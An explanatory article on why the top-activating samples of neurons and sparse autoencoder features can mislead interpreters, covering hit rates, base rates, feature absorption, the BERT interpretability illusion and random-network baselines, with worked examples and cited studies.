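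Agreement was lowest for the highest activations, which are the ones researchers usually name. The high agreement in the lower clusters is partly agreement on default labels, so it doesn't mean that those activations are easier to explain. Among the highest activations, many differences were between closely related names, such as "CD player" and "video player". In other cases, the images clearly shared a pattern, but the list had no word for it.

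The follow-up also extends the earlier finding to a different task. In a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart, the lower activations matched general concepts such as water and sky, while explaining the higher activations well required concepts for species and colours.

### Polysemantic units with uniform top samples

If a unit responds to unrelated things at different strengths, its top samples may show only one of them. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, report that many polysemantic neurons seem to have a single meaning until one looks at their weaker activations. They studied a language model with one layer of 512 neurons. One of them responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

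Bricken and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in the same model that responds to Arabic script. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature's direction. But when they looked through the top 20 samples of every neuron, they found Arabic in only one sample, for one neuron. Anyone who relied on these samples would have concluded that the model had no particular response to Arabic.

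In image models, a study that considered only the highest activations found unrelated concepts in the labels of 31% of units. La Rosa and colleagues later inspected the labels of 128 units by hand and counted a unit as polysemantic unless its labels for all five clusters were related. About 85% were polysemantic by this standard. The labels of neuron 368, for example, include windmills, closets and amusement parks at different levels of activation.

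Checking five ranges gives more chances to find something unrelated than checking one, so the jump from 31% to 85% doesn't show that lower activations are more mixed than higher ones. If each of the five clusters had an independent 31% chance of a mixed label, about 84% of units would have a mixed label in at least one (1 − 0.69⁵). The default labels in the lowest cluster may also add to the count, and the researchers describe these judgements as subjective. The figures do show that a uniform set of top samples gives little reassurance, since most units that pass the check at the top would fail it in a lower range.

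Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, recorded neuron activations in four language models, including Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-2, on texts with known categories, such as news about business, sport, or science and technology. Each neuron's activations for a given category formed a roughly bell-shaped curve. In the neurons most strongly associated with a category, the curves for different categories had different centres and limited overlap.

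One Llama neuron responds mainly to science and technology. Articles near the centre of its curve for that category were about microchips and processors, while those near the upper end mixed technology with business, such as subscription plans for wireless internet. A search for top samples would therefore miss the clearest examples of the category.

Haider and colleagues tested whether these ranges matter to the model's output. For each neuron and category, they calculated the mean activation μ and standard deviation σ, and defined the category's range as μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where τ sets the width. They then suppressed the neuron only when its activation fell within that range. This reduced the model's performance on other categories less than masking the whole neuron did, with a difference of up to 25 percentage points (up to 14 for Llama). This advantage implies that the curves do not overlap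 completely.

But the curves overlapped heavily in GPT-2's early layers and only began to separate around the fifth or sixth layer. Neurons with a weak link to a category showed the most overlap. The categories are also very broad, so a unit can have a distinct range of activations for business news without anyone knowing what in the articles activates it.

### Weak activations as noise

The evidence so far comes mostly from neurons and channels. Researchers who work with sparse autoencoder features are often less concerned about weak activations, arguing that these may be little more than interference from other features and that they hardly affect the output.

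Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with their Arabic feature. Arabic script suits the test because a program can recognise it from the characters alone. It made up 0.13% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data but 81% of those on which the feature was active, which is the feature's overall label fit. The label fit was 98% for activations above 5 but only 25% when the feature was barely active.

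Only 25% of the weakest activations are on Arabic script, but that is still about 190 times the share of Arabic in the data, so even these activations carry a good deal of information about the script. Some apparent noise can also come from the test. Bricken and colleagues found another feature that responds to DNA sequences, and at lower activations a simple program often failed to recognise the text as DNA. When they read a sample of these cases, all but two involved DNA sequences written with spaces or other characters that the program didn't allow for.

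In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found the same decline in a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet. They took about 1,000 activations for each of four features and had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the feature's label fitted the text, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Ratings were consistently high for strong activations and fell as the activations got weaker. The four features were chosen because they have straightforward meanings, so they probably show the pattern at its clearest.

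Templeton and colleagues consider several explanations for the decline besides interference. The strength of an activation could reflect the model's confidence that the concept is present, or how central an example is to the concept. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, responds weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions. If strength reflects centrality, these weak activations are part of what the feature represents, much as in the progressive specialisation of image units. The autoencoder may also have separated the features imperfectly, or the label may be slightly wrong in a way that shows only at lower activations.

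If weak activations are interference, a label based on top samples can safely ignore them, but if they are responses to related things, "the Golden Gate Bridge" is too narrow. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right, because a text about another San Francisco landmark would lower the score in either case.

Templeton and colleagues do not expect very weak activations to be "especially meaningful". They point out that rounding them to zero improves the label fit at the low end without increasing the autoencoder's reconstruction error much. This is good evidence that very weak activations add little to the autoencoder's copy of the model's activations, but it doesn't directly show that the model's output would stay the same without them.

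### Dense and sparse units

Considering how often each kind of unit is active helps reconcile the two views. Both sides agree that a strong activation has more effect than a weak one, but they disagree about the total effect, which also depends on how many weak activations there are.

Channels in an image classifier are dense, meaning that each has some activation on a large share of images. The bottom half of the ranking can therefore still carry 23% of the average ResNet-50 channel's effect. Looking only at the top samples for such units misses most of the effect and sometimes a second meaning, as with neuron 136. The view that weak activations are noise holds only close to zero, where the results of La Rosa and colleagues suggest there is usually no concept to name. The language-model neurons that Haider and colleagues studied are also dense, and the middle of their activation range can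 be more informative than the top.

A sparse autoencoder feature, by contrast, has an activation of exactly zero on nearly every input, so setting it to zero there changes nothing. In the smallest autoencoder that Templeton and colleagues trained, with about a million features, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The average feature was therefore active on less than 0.03% of tokens and could have an effect only on those. Among those tokens, the strong activations matter most. Bricken and colleagues weighted each activation of the Arabic feature by its strength and found that most of the total came from Arabic text. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the scores for the next token is roughly proportional to its activation, so this weighting is a reasonable stand-in for Top Impact. They concede that the argument is less secure for models with many layers.

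Sparse features are also easier to explain across their range. Bricken and colleagues drew samples evenly from 11 intervals between zero and the maximum activation. One member of the team then rated how well each interval fitted an overall interpretation, without knowing whether it came from a feature or a neuron. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, with anything above 8 counted as quite interpretable. However, higher intervals fitted better than lower ones, and the researchers accept that some polysemanticity may still be hidden in the low activations.

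A label from top samples is a better guide to a sparse feature than to a neuron, but the top samples are still a small part of what activates the feature. An average feature in the million-feature autoencoder could be active on up to about 2,900 of every 10 million tokens, and the usual display shows 20 passages. Whether the label fits the rest depends on the feature. The label for the Arabic feature fits nearly all the strong activations. Bricken and colleagues could establish this only because a program can check every token for Arabic script, and most features have no such test.

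## If all the top samples show dogs, is the unit a dog detector?

A dog detector should be active when an image shows a dog and inactive when it doesn't. Top samples can't show whether a unit does either, because researchers choose them by the unit's activation and only afterwards look at what they contain. Similarly, all lottery winners bought a ticket, but we can't tell from this how often ticket buyers win. To find out how often dogs activate the unit, we would have to start from images of dogs, just as we would have to start from ticket buyers to find out how often they win.

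### Counting the dogs that the unit misses

In an invented example, a probe dataset has 50,000 images, 5,000 of which show dogs. A unit is active on 1,000 images, 600 of which show dogs, and the 20 images that activate it most strongly all show dogs.

| | Dog | No dog | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Unit inactive | 4,400 | 44,600 | 49,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 45,000 | 50,000 |

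The label "dog" fits 100% of the top 20 images but only 60% of all the active images. The unit activates on 600 of the 5,000 dog images, a hit rate of 12%, so it misses 88% of the dogs. It also activates on 400 of the 45,000 images without dogs, a false-alarm rate of about 0.9%.

The same top 20 could come from a unit that is active on all 5,000 dog images and nothing else, with a hit rate of 100%, or from one that is active on those 20 images alone, with a hit rate of 0.4%. Knowing how often the unit is active helps a little, because it limits how high the hit rate can be. A unit that is active on only 1,000 images can't have a hit rate above 20%, even if all 1,000 show dogs.

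### Why base rates matter

Bayes' rule connects the three rates to the base rate, P(label), which is the share of all images that carry the label:

P(label | active) = P(active | label) P(label) ÷ [P(active | label) P(label) + P(active | no label) P(no label)]

For the invented unit, this is 0.12 × 0.1 ÷ (0.12 × 0.1 + 0.0089 × 0.9), or 0.6, the label fit in the table. The rule is easier to use with odds. The unit is 13.5 times as likely to be active on a dog as on anything else (12% divided by 0.89%), so its activation multiplies the odds of a dog by 13.5. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become 1.5 to 1, which is again 60%.

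With the same hit rate and false-alarm rate, label fit falls to 12% if only 1% of the images show dogs and rises to 93% if half do. Label fit therefore depends on the mix of images as well as on the unit. When a concept is rare, most of the images that activate its unit can lack the concept, even if the unit has a low false-alarm rate.

### Butterfly units in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues looked for this gap in real units in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020). In 2014, Zhou and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of its top 60 images fitted one theme and that theme was an object. Gale and colleagues ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through AlexNet, an early image classifier, and kept the 721,536 it classified correctly. They compared several measures of selectivity on 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

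One measure, close to the 2014 criterion, was the largest share of a unit's top 60 images that belonged to a single ImageNet class. In the last hidden layer, fc7, this share was above 90% for 14 of the 2,239 units tested. A second measure compared the unit's average activation on a class, μ, with its average on all other images, ν, as (μ − ν) ÷ (μ + ν). On this measure, 1,487 units in the same layer scored above 0.9. But the two measures often give conflicting results. For the hidden unit with the highest score on the second measure, 0.94, only 11% of the top 100 images came from that class.

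Neither measure takes account of how many images of the class the unit misses. Unit 1199 in layer fc6 looks like a detector of Monarch butterflies, since 59 of its top 60 images are Monarchs. But the dataset has 1,241 Monarchs, and they are spread over the unit's whole activation range. For 72 of them, the activation is zero. The rates depend heavily on where one sets the threshold for "active", as these figures, partly worked out from the counts in the paper, show:

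| Threshold for unit fc6.1199 | Label fit | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 60 images | 98% | 5% | 0.0001% |
| Largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate | about 1% | 82–94% | at most 12% |
| Any activation above zero | about 1% | 94% | about 17% |

The unit misses nearly all the Monarchs with a high threshold and detects most of them with a low one, but then about 99% of the images that activate it show something else. Gale and colleagues call this 99% a false-alarm rate, though it is one minus the label fit. They report that the rate was at least 96% for every unit they tested.

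That result sounds worse than it is, because an average ImageNet class makes up only 0.1% of the images. Even a unit with a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would be wrong in 91% of its activations. A fairer test is to raise the threshold until no image from another class exceeds it, then measure what share of the class still does. For the best unit in the network, fc7.255, that share was only 8% of the Monarchs, although 97% of its top images were Monarchs. A single mislabelled photograph could distort this score, but Gale and colleagues found a similar pattern when they allowed 5% of the images above the threshold to come from other classes.

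Across all units, the share of a unit's top images that came from one class had a correlation of only 0.15 with the unit's largest gap between hit rate and false-alarm rate. Top samples that all show one class are therefore a poor guide to how well a unit separates a class from everything else.

The label "Monarch" may be too specific. Changing it to "butterfly" would turn some false alarms into hits, but it couldn't explain the 72 Monarchs with zero activation, since they are butterflies too. Gale and colleagues suggest that the unit responds to some unknown feature that is more common in Monarchs than in other classes. This could account for both the false alarms and the misses, but it would mean that the unit detects that feature rather than Monarchs.

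They also describe a unit, conv5.183, that someone could easily have labelled "dog". People who saw synthetic images made to activate it said the images showed dogs, and the photograph that activated it most was of a flat-coated retriever. Yet the class with the highest average activation was "monitor".

### Bus units in newer networks

AlexNet dates from 2012, so Gale and colleagues also checked VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They took the units that Network Dissection, which compares activation maps with outlined objects, had identified as bus detectors. They tested these units on 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed buses. For each network, the table gives a unit with the highest Network Dissection score for "bus".

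| Network and training images | Unit | Buses that activate it | Other images that activate it | Buses in its top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 494 | 99.0% | 82.4% | 0 |
| GoogLeNet, Places-365 | 824 | 100% | 91.4% | 27 |
| VGG-16, Places-365 | 191 | 99.0% | 63.9% | 45 |

These units respond to nearly every bus, but also to most other images. None of the 49 bus units in the three networks had more than 58 buses among its top 100 images. Unit 494 had none, although its average activation was about three times as high on buses as on other images. Someone who looked only at its top samples would not connect it with buses, so choosing images by activation can hide a unit's link to a concept as well as exaggerate it.

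The test is somewhat harsh because buses are only 0.3% of the images. ImageNet also gives each photograph just one label, so a street scene with a bus in the background may count as a false alarm. Even so, buses make up 45 of the top 100 images, which is 150 times their share of the dataset. The VGG-16 unit's activation is clearly related to buses, but it doesn't by itself show that a bus is present.

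### Error margins for neuron labels

Dalal and colleagues proposed in 2024 that every neuron label should come with an error margin, based on how often images without the label activate the neuron. They studied the 64 neurons in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50V2 trained to recognise scenes. They measured activations on images from a web search for each label, then on 1,050 photographs from ADE20K, a collection in which people have marked the objects. The table gives the false-alarm rates for two neurons, with thresholds as a share of each neuron's maximum activation.

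| Label | Images | Above 0 | Above 20% | Above 40% | Above 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central reservation | Web search | 85.0% | 58.0% | 19.7% | 2.9% |
| Central reservation | ADE20K | 44.9% | 34.3% | 14.9% | 3.8% |
| Buffet | Web search | 32.7% | 12.4% | 3.7% | 0.8% |
| Buffet | ADE20K | 40.1% | 25.8% | 9.5% | 1.8% |

At the lowest threshold, the central-reservation neuron has a hit rate of 95.5% on the web images, but its activation multiplies the odds that an image shows a central reservation by only 1.12. If 5% of images had one, activation would raise the probability to just 5.6%. A higher threshold makes activation stronger evidence, but it can only lower the hit rate.

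The buffet neuron's error rates are higher on ADE20K than on the web-search images at every threshold, and roughly double at thresholds of 20% and above, so an error margin measured on one collection of images may not hold on another. The share of detections that are wrong can also be far higher than the margin. If 1% of images showed a buffet, at least 94% of the neuron's activations above the 20% threshold would be on images without one, based on the web-search figures and the highest possible hit rate (83.6%).

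### Feature absorption

Even sparse autoencoder features, whose strong activations often fit the label well, can systematically miss particular cases that a detector should catch. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found this in *A is for Absorption* by studying autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They chose a property that a program can check, the first letter of a token. In one autoencoder, feature 6510 appears to represent "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", even though the model can correctly give that word's first letter.

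A different feature, 1085, activates on "short" and its variants. Its direction contains about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's does, but its activation is about five times as large, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating feature 1085 affected the model's answer for "short" far more than ablating any other feature did. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from it, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. The information about the first letter was still present in a feature that anyone would label "short".

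Chanin and colleagues call this "feature absorption" and trace it to training, which rewards an autoencoder for copying a layer's activations accurately with few active features. The autoencoder could represent "short" with two features, one for the word and one for its first letter. But because "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can build the letter into the word's feature and leave the first-letter feature off. The copy is just as accurate with one fewer active feature.

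The researchers confirmed this on artificial data with four known features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. When the researchers made a specific feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only together with a general one, present in 25%, the autoencoder learned a general unit that was off whenever the specific feature was present. That unit had a label fit of 100%, because it was never active without the general feature, but a hit rate of only 80%, because it missed the inputs that also contained the specific feature.

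A reader can't detect such a gap from the top samples. In twenty passages with words that start with S, the absence of "short" doesn't stand out, because nearly all other S words are missing too.

Absorption occurred in every autoencoder that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds that Google DeepMind had released, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. Their measure counts only cases where one other feature clearly takes over, so it probably understates the problem. Changing the sparsity doesn't solve it, because autoencoders with few active features tended to have high label fit but low hit rates on the first-letter task, while those with many tended to have the reverse. None did as well as a linear classifier trained to recognise the letters.

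### How often features miss similar texts

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) found a way to estimate something close to the hit rate for any frequent feature, even if no program can check its label. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts also activated the feature. They used no label, so a badly worded label couldn't lower the score.

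In an autoencoder with about a million features, most of those tested did well. But of the 1,347 features that scored as highly interpretable on a standard test, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Flaws in the new texts don't seem to explain this. In a blind check, people judged 79% of the texts that didn't activate their feature to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the texts that did.

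These scores are probably optimistic. Tian and colleagues had to exclude nearly 80% of the features they sampled because the features were too rare or were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. Texts modelled on the known examples will also rarely include an exception like "short". Larger autoencoders did worse here too, averaging 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000.

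Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so it is hard to tell whether a miss comes from a flaw in the autoencoder or from mistaken expectations of it. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known features. They scored each autoencoder unit with F1, which combines label fit and hit rate into one score with a maximum of 1. The best type of autoencoder reached about 0.88, while linear classifiers trained on the right answers averaged 0.97.

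That best type was the Matryoshka autoencoder, which encourages general features by requiring its first few features to reconstruct the activations on their own. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) report that Matryoshka autoencoders and their own hierarchical design both show less absorption than a standard autoencoder. *C²R* (2026) reports that changing the training objective also reduces absorption. None of these designs eliminates it, and Tian and colleagues found that Matryoshka features also miss more of the similar texts as the autoencoder grows.

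Sometimes the feature is consistent but its label is too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the example of a feature active on "Tom" only after "Hello". If every example contains "Hello Tom", a language model will probably label the feature "Tom", which fits all the examples but has a low hit rate elsewhere. In an informal check that turned labels into search patterns, about half of the labels were nearly perfect and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

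### Units that are useful without being detectors

One reply is that no single unit has to recognise dogs, because later layers combine many units and each needs to contribute only some evidence. The invented unit misses 88% of the dogs, but when it is active, the probability of a dog rises from 10% to 60%. Gale and colleagues accept that the most selective units matter in this way, citing an ablation study in which removing such units tended to harm recognition of their own class more than recognition of other classes.

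A group of neurons can respond more selectively to a concept than a single neuron does, as in the network Dalal and colleagues studied. Neuron 22 is active on 99% of web images of skyscrapers, but also on 55% of other images. Neurons 22, 54 and 63 are all active on 95% of the skyscraper images and 29% of the others. Adding neuron 26 changes these figures to 81% and 13%, so the larger group gives fewer false alarms but misses more skyscrapers.

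A unit can also help researchers discover something they weren't looking for. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that features are especially good for this, even if other methods are better at finding a known concept. For example, an auditor might use features to find an unexpected concept that biases a model's decisions. A feature that is active in only some of the relevant cases can still point to such a concept, and the auditor can then test for it with a better tool.

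The reply is right about usefulness, but that doesn't justify the word "detector". Gale and colleagues admit that the term is partly a matter of definition. They suggest, as one reasonable standard, that a unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms at some threshold. The invented unit has more hits (600) than false alarms (400), but fewer hits than misses (4,400).

The misses matter most when someone treats an inactive unit as evidence that the concept is absent. Dogs appear in 9% of the images on which the invented unit is inactive, compared with 10% of all images, so its inactivity is almost no evidence that an image has no dog. Tian and colleagues raise the same concern about a feature that seems to represent harmful requests. Anyone using it to screen messages would need to know how many harmful requests it misses, and the texts that activate it can't show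 that.

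## Would other data or a random direction give equally convincing samples?

How strongly fifteen top-activating images of dogs suggest that a unit represents something depends on what else would produce such a set. Even a researcher who avoids the word "detector" may take the images as proof, because fifteen dogs seem unlikely to come up by chance. But if a random mixture of neurons or an untrained network gives equally similar images, the dogs are poor evidence that the unit is special. If the same unit gives dogs from one image collection and buses from another, the label "dog" describes the collection as much as the unit.

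### A BERT neuron in three corpora

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, came across this problem while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, a Google language model. They first searched a corpus of questions from Quora. The sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in the last layer asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. From these sentences alone, a researcher could easily have labelled the neuron "song meanings".

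But among passages from Wikipedia, the top sentences for the same neuron described historical events and began with a date. In a corpus of novels, the top sentences were about characters taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

To find out how common this is, the researchers ran 624,712 sentences from four corpora through BERT: the Quora questions, the Wikipedia passages, a larger random sample of Wikipedia, and the novels. For each sentence, they recorded the last layer's 768 neuron activations for a special token at the start, which researchers often use as a summary of the sentence. They also made random directions by adding up the 768 activations with random weights.

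Annotators then looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Each set was the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or a random draw from a corpus. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether its sentences were top samples or random draws. A pattern could be a topic, a phrase or a feature of form, such as length, and it had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

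| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Random directions | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| Random draws | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

The top sentences have something in common, since agreed patterns were nearly six times as frequent in the neurons' sets as in random draws. But they were just as frequent for random directions. A pattern is therefore evidence that sentences at the far end of a direction resemble each other, but not that neurons are more worth examining than other directions. The study is small and could have missed a difference of ten points between neurons and random directions.

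The patterns also changed with the corpus. After the researchers merged patterns that meant the same thing, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

The annotators probably read some patterns into the samples. In 15 of the 29 random draws, at least one annotator found a pattern. They also differed in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions, while another recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions. One person's impression that a set is coherent is therefore much weaker evidence than independent agreement between two people.

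### Why almost any direction has coherent top samples

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. We can treat a sentence's 768 numbers as the coordinates of a point x. Its activation for a direction v is the dot product x·v, which measures how far the point lies along v. If v has length 1, then for any two sentences x and y,

|x·v − y·v| ≤ |x − y|

Sentences that are close together therefore have similar activations in every direction. BERT also tends to place sentences with similar meanings close together. If a question about an Eric Clapton song lies furthest along some direction, other questions about songs will have activations nearly as high, and they can fill most of the top ten even if the direction has nothing to do with songs in general.

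Sentences with similar activations can be far apart. The middle of the activation range contains sentences from many clusters, but only a few clusters reach the far end, so the samples there look uniform.

An invented example with two coordinates instead of 768 shows how the pattern can depend on the corpus. The neuron's activation is the first coordinate, and the activation along the random direction is 0.6 times the first coordinate plus 0.8 times the second.

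| Cluster of sentences | Corpus | Centre | Neuron's activation | Random direction's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song meanings | A | (10, 2) | 10 | 7.6 |
| Mathematics questions | A | (3, 9) | 3 | 9.0 |
| Dated events | B | (8, −4) | 8 | 1.6 |
| School districts | B | (1, 6) | 1 | 5.4 |

The neuron's top samples are about songs in corpus A and dated events in corpus B. The random direction's top samples are about mathematics in corpus A and school districts in corpus B. All four sets would look coherent, but none of these topics would work as a label in both corpora.

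As in this example, each corpus mostly fills its own region of BERT's activation space. A linear classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from with high accuracy. When the researchers compared the top ten activations for two corpora at a time, the ranges overlapped in only 38% of cases. In the rest, every top sentence from one corpus had a higher activation than every top sentence from the other. Pooling the corpora wouldn't solve the problem, because in those cases the top ten would include no sentences from the corpus with the lower activations.

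The researchers also tested whether the patterns come from local clusters. They compared the distances among a direction's top sentences with the distances from those sentences to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The two sets of distances overlapped more for directions with a pattern (average score 0.026) than for those without (0.010). This fits the local-cluster explanation but doesn't show how much of the coherence comes from clusters.

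Some sentences are also far from all the others, so they rank among the top samples in many directions. One Quora question, about a line in a Dr. Dre song, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 neurons. The most distant 1% of questions filled 48% of all top-ten places. But the illusion persisted when the researchers removed the most distant 1% or 10%, so these outliers can't be the whole cause.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

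Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which BERT might represent a concept. A global concept becomes more common as you move along a direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept becomes more common along a direction only within the region that one dataset occupies. A local concept is a cluster, such as a group of sentences about mathematics, with no direction along which the concept becomes steadily more common.

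To look for the first two kinds, they took 915 tokens that occur at least 100 times in every corpus. For each neuron, they sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a token's frequency rose or fell steadily from the lowest group to the highest. A random ordering of five groups would pass this test 1.7% of the time. In any single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs passed, but only 1.9% passed in all four.

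So most of these trends depend on the corpus. Still, if the trends in the four corpora were unrelated, only about 0.5% of pairs would pass in all of them, so BERT seems to have some global concepts. The tokens that passed most often were common words such as "can", "is", "are" and "was". Few people would name these words after reading ten sentences about songs. Neurons in BERT's last layer can therefore carry consistent information that people can easily miss when they read only the top samples.

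The main experiment covers only the last layer of one model and a single summary of each sentence. The researchers looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too.

### Random directions in image models

The claim that random directions look as meaningful as neurons came from work on image models. In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most strongly activated single units with those that most strongly activated random directions in the same layer. The images within each set seemed to share a meaning, and the researchers concluded that meaning lies in the layer as a whole rather than in its individual units.

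Cosma Shalizi's *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks"* (2014) points out a weakness in both the original claim about units and this criticism of it: people are very good at finding links between random things. In one experiment, people who saw random lists of words came up with themes such as "related to motel service". Shalizi therefore asks how much meaning people would find in an equally large set of random images. The BERT study later made this comparison for sentences, which produced its 14% figure.

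In 2017, Zhou and colleagues tested the claim by measuring how well units match outlined objects across a whole dataset. They applied a random rotation to the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which replaces each unit with a mixture of all of them but loses no information. The number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller drops. The network's accuracy barely changed. It was 51.7% after they retrained the layers above the rotated one, compared with 51.9% without the rotation.

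Channels in this layer therefore match concepts better than random directions do. This is compatible with what Szegedy and colleagues saw, because they looked only at top images. Zhou and colleagues found that some random mixtures, such as one that matched heads, also had top patches that looked highly consistent. The difference appeared only when they scored the match over the whole dataset.

An experiment in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) may help explain why neurons match concepts better than random directions do in some layers. Rotating a layer's activations reduced the number of units that matched a concept in a normal ResNet-50, but not in a version with no activation function at that layer. An activation function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which favors aligning concepts with single neurons during training. The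 outputs of BERT's last layer don't pass through such a function, which could partly explain why its neurons did no better than random directions. It's also possible that BERT's neurons would have done better on a test that went beyond the top ten sentences.

Human participants predicted the responses of dictionary-based units better than those of neurons, which also suggests that directions are not all alike.

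### Networks that have learned nothing

A random direction in a trained network can still benefit from what the network has learned. A stricter comparison uses a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models from the Pythia family, which range from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used each model in several versions:

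- the normal, trained model;
- the model as it was before training;
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random numbers of similar size, either with or without keeping the trained vectors for each token;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token occurred, so that no token had a consistent meaning.

For each autoencoder, a language model wrote labels for 100 features based on examples that strongly activate them. To score a label, a language model was given passages with some tokens marked and used only the label to judge whether the feature was active on those tokens.

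The control scored close to chance. But in the largest model, the random networks' scores overlapped with the trained network's. These scores were further apart in the smaller models, which fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that such scores distinguish trained from random one-layer networks.

A network that has learned nothing can still have features with accurate labels, apparently because it gives the same word a consistent vector, which an autoencoder can find. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, for example, one feature's top samples all contained the word "papers", and another's all contained "trainers". The label about the word "papers" was probably right.

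Suppose the input to a single layer is a sum of a few active components, x = Dz, where D holds the components' directions and z holds their amounts, most of which are zero. Multiplying by random weights W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not z, so the structure that an autoencoder is trained to find is still there. Heap and colleagues also found in small simulations that random networks may make this structure more pronounced. They leave open which effect explains their results.

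A label can thus accurately describe what activates a feature without being evidence that the network has learned anything. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained model, it spread over more tokens in later layers, while in the random versions most features remained tied to one or a few. Only the trained model had features that responded to many different tokens and also had accurate labels. The researchers stress that their result is about average scores and doesn't show that autoencoders miss what a trained network has learned.

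### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. The encoder determines when each feature is active, and the decoder holds the direction that each feature adds to the copy. In one version, the decoder's directions had to stay close to their random starting values. A language model labelled 200 features of each autoencoder, using up to 15 top passages per feature. It then used each label to predict whether the feature would be active on 100 other passages, where guessing would be right half the time.

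For one common design, the average accuracy was 0.90 with normal training and 0.88 with the restricted decoder. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that high scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features, though they say this is not a verdict against autoencoders.

This version was only partly random, because its directions could turn by up to 37 degrees. In a layer with 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, but a 37-degree turn could raise a direction's similarity to a particular concept to about 0.6. The encoder could also still learn when each feature should be active.

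The version with a frozen random encoder is closer to BERT's random directions, because what each feature responds to is fixed in advance, apart from the threshold. Only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Random directions therefore did much worse than trained features when labels were used to predict activations of varying strength. In BERT, they did as well as neurons, but people only had to find a pattern in the top ten samples. The studies differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but the contrast suggests that predicting activations is a harder test than finding a pattern.

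Researchers could also check whether a feature recurs when they retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) finds that features from a randomly initialised GPT-2 can also have high label scores but don't recur in this way.

Coherent top samples, or even an accurate label, are weak evidence of a learned concept unless we know how often a suitable baseline would do as well. A unit that does better than the baseline carries information beyond what the baseline captures. AlexNet's channels pass such a test against random mixtures, and so do the features in trained language models that respond to many different words but still have accurate labels.

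### Changing the probe dataset of an image model

The labels given to neurons in image models also depend on the probe dataset. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) used Network Dissection to label the neurons of a ResNet18 trained to recognise places. They did this twice, first with 19,733 images from ADE20k and then with 10,103 images from Pascal, another collection with outlined objects. Of the 123 neurons that matched a concept well enough to get a label both times, 60 got two very different labels.

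| Neuron | Label from ADE20k | Label from Pascal | Score on ADE20k | Score on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus | bus | 0.067 | 0.200 |
| 446 | pool table | television | 0.193 | 0.086 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 384 | washer | bicycle | 0.043 | 0.201 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |

The appendix to the preprint, *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022), lists every neuron and counts 69 very different pairs rather than 60. Only 7 of these 69 neurons scored above the usual threshold of 0.04 for both of their labels, so the researchers conclude that polysemantic neurons do not explain the result.

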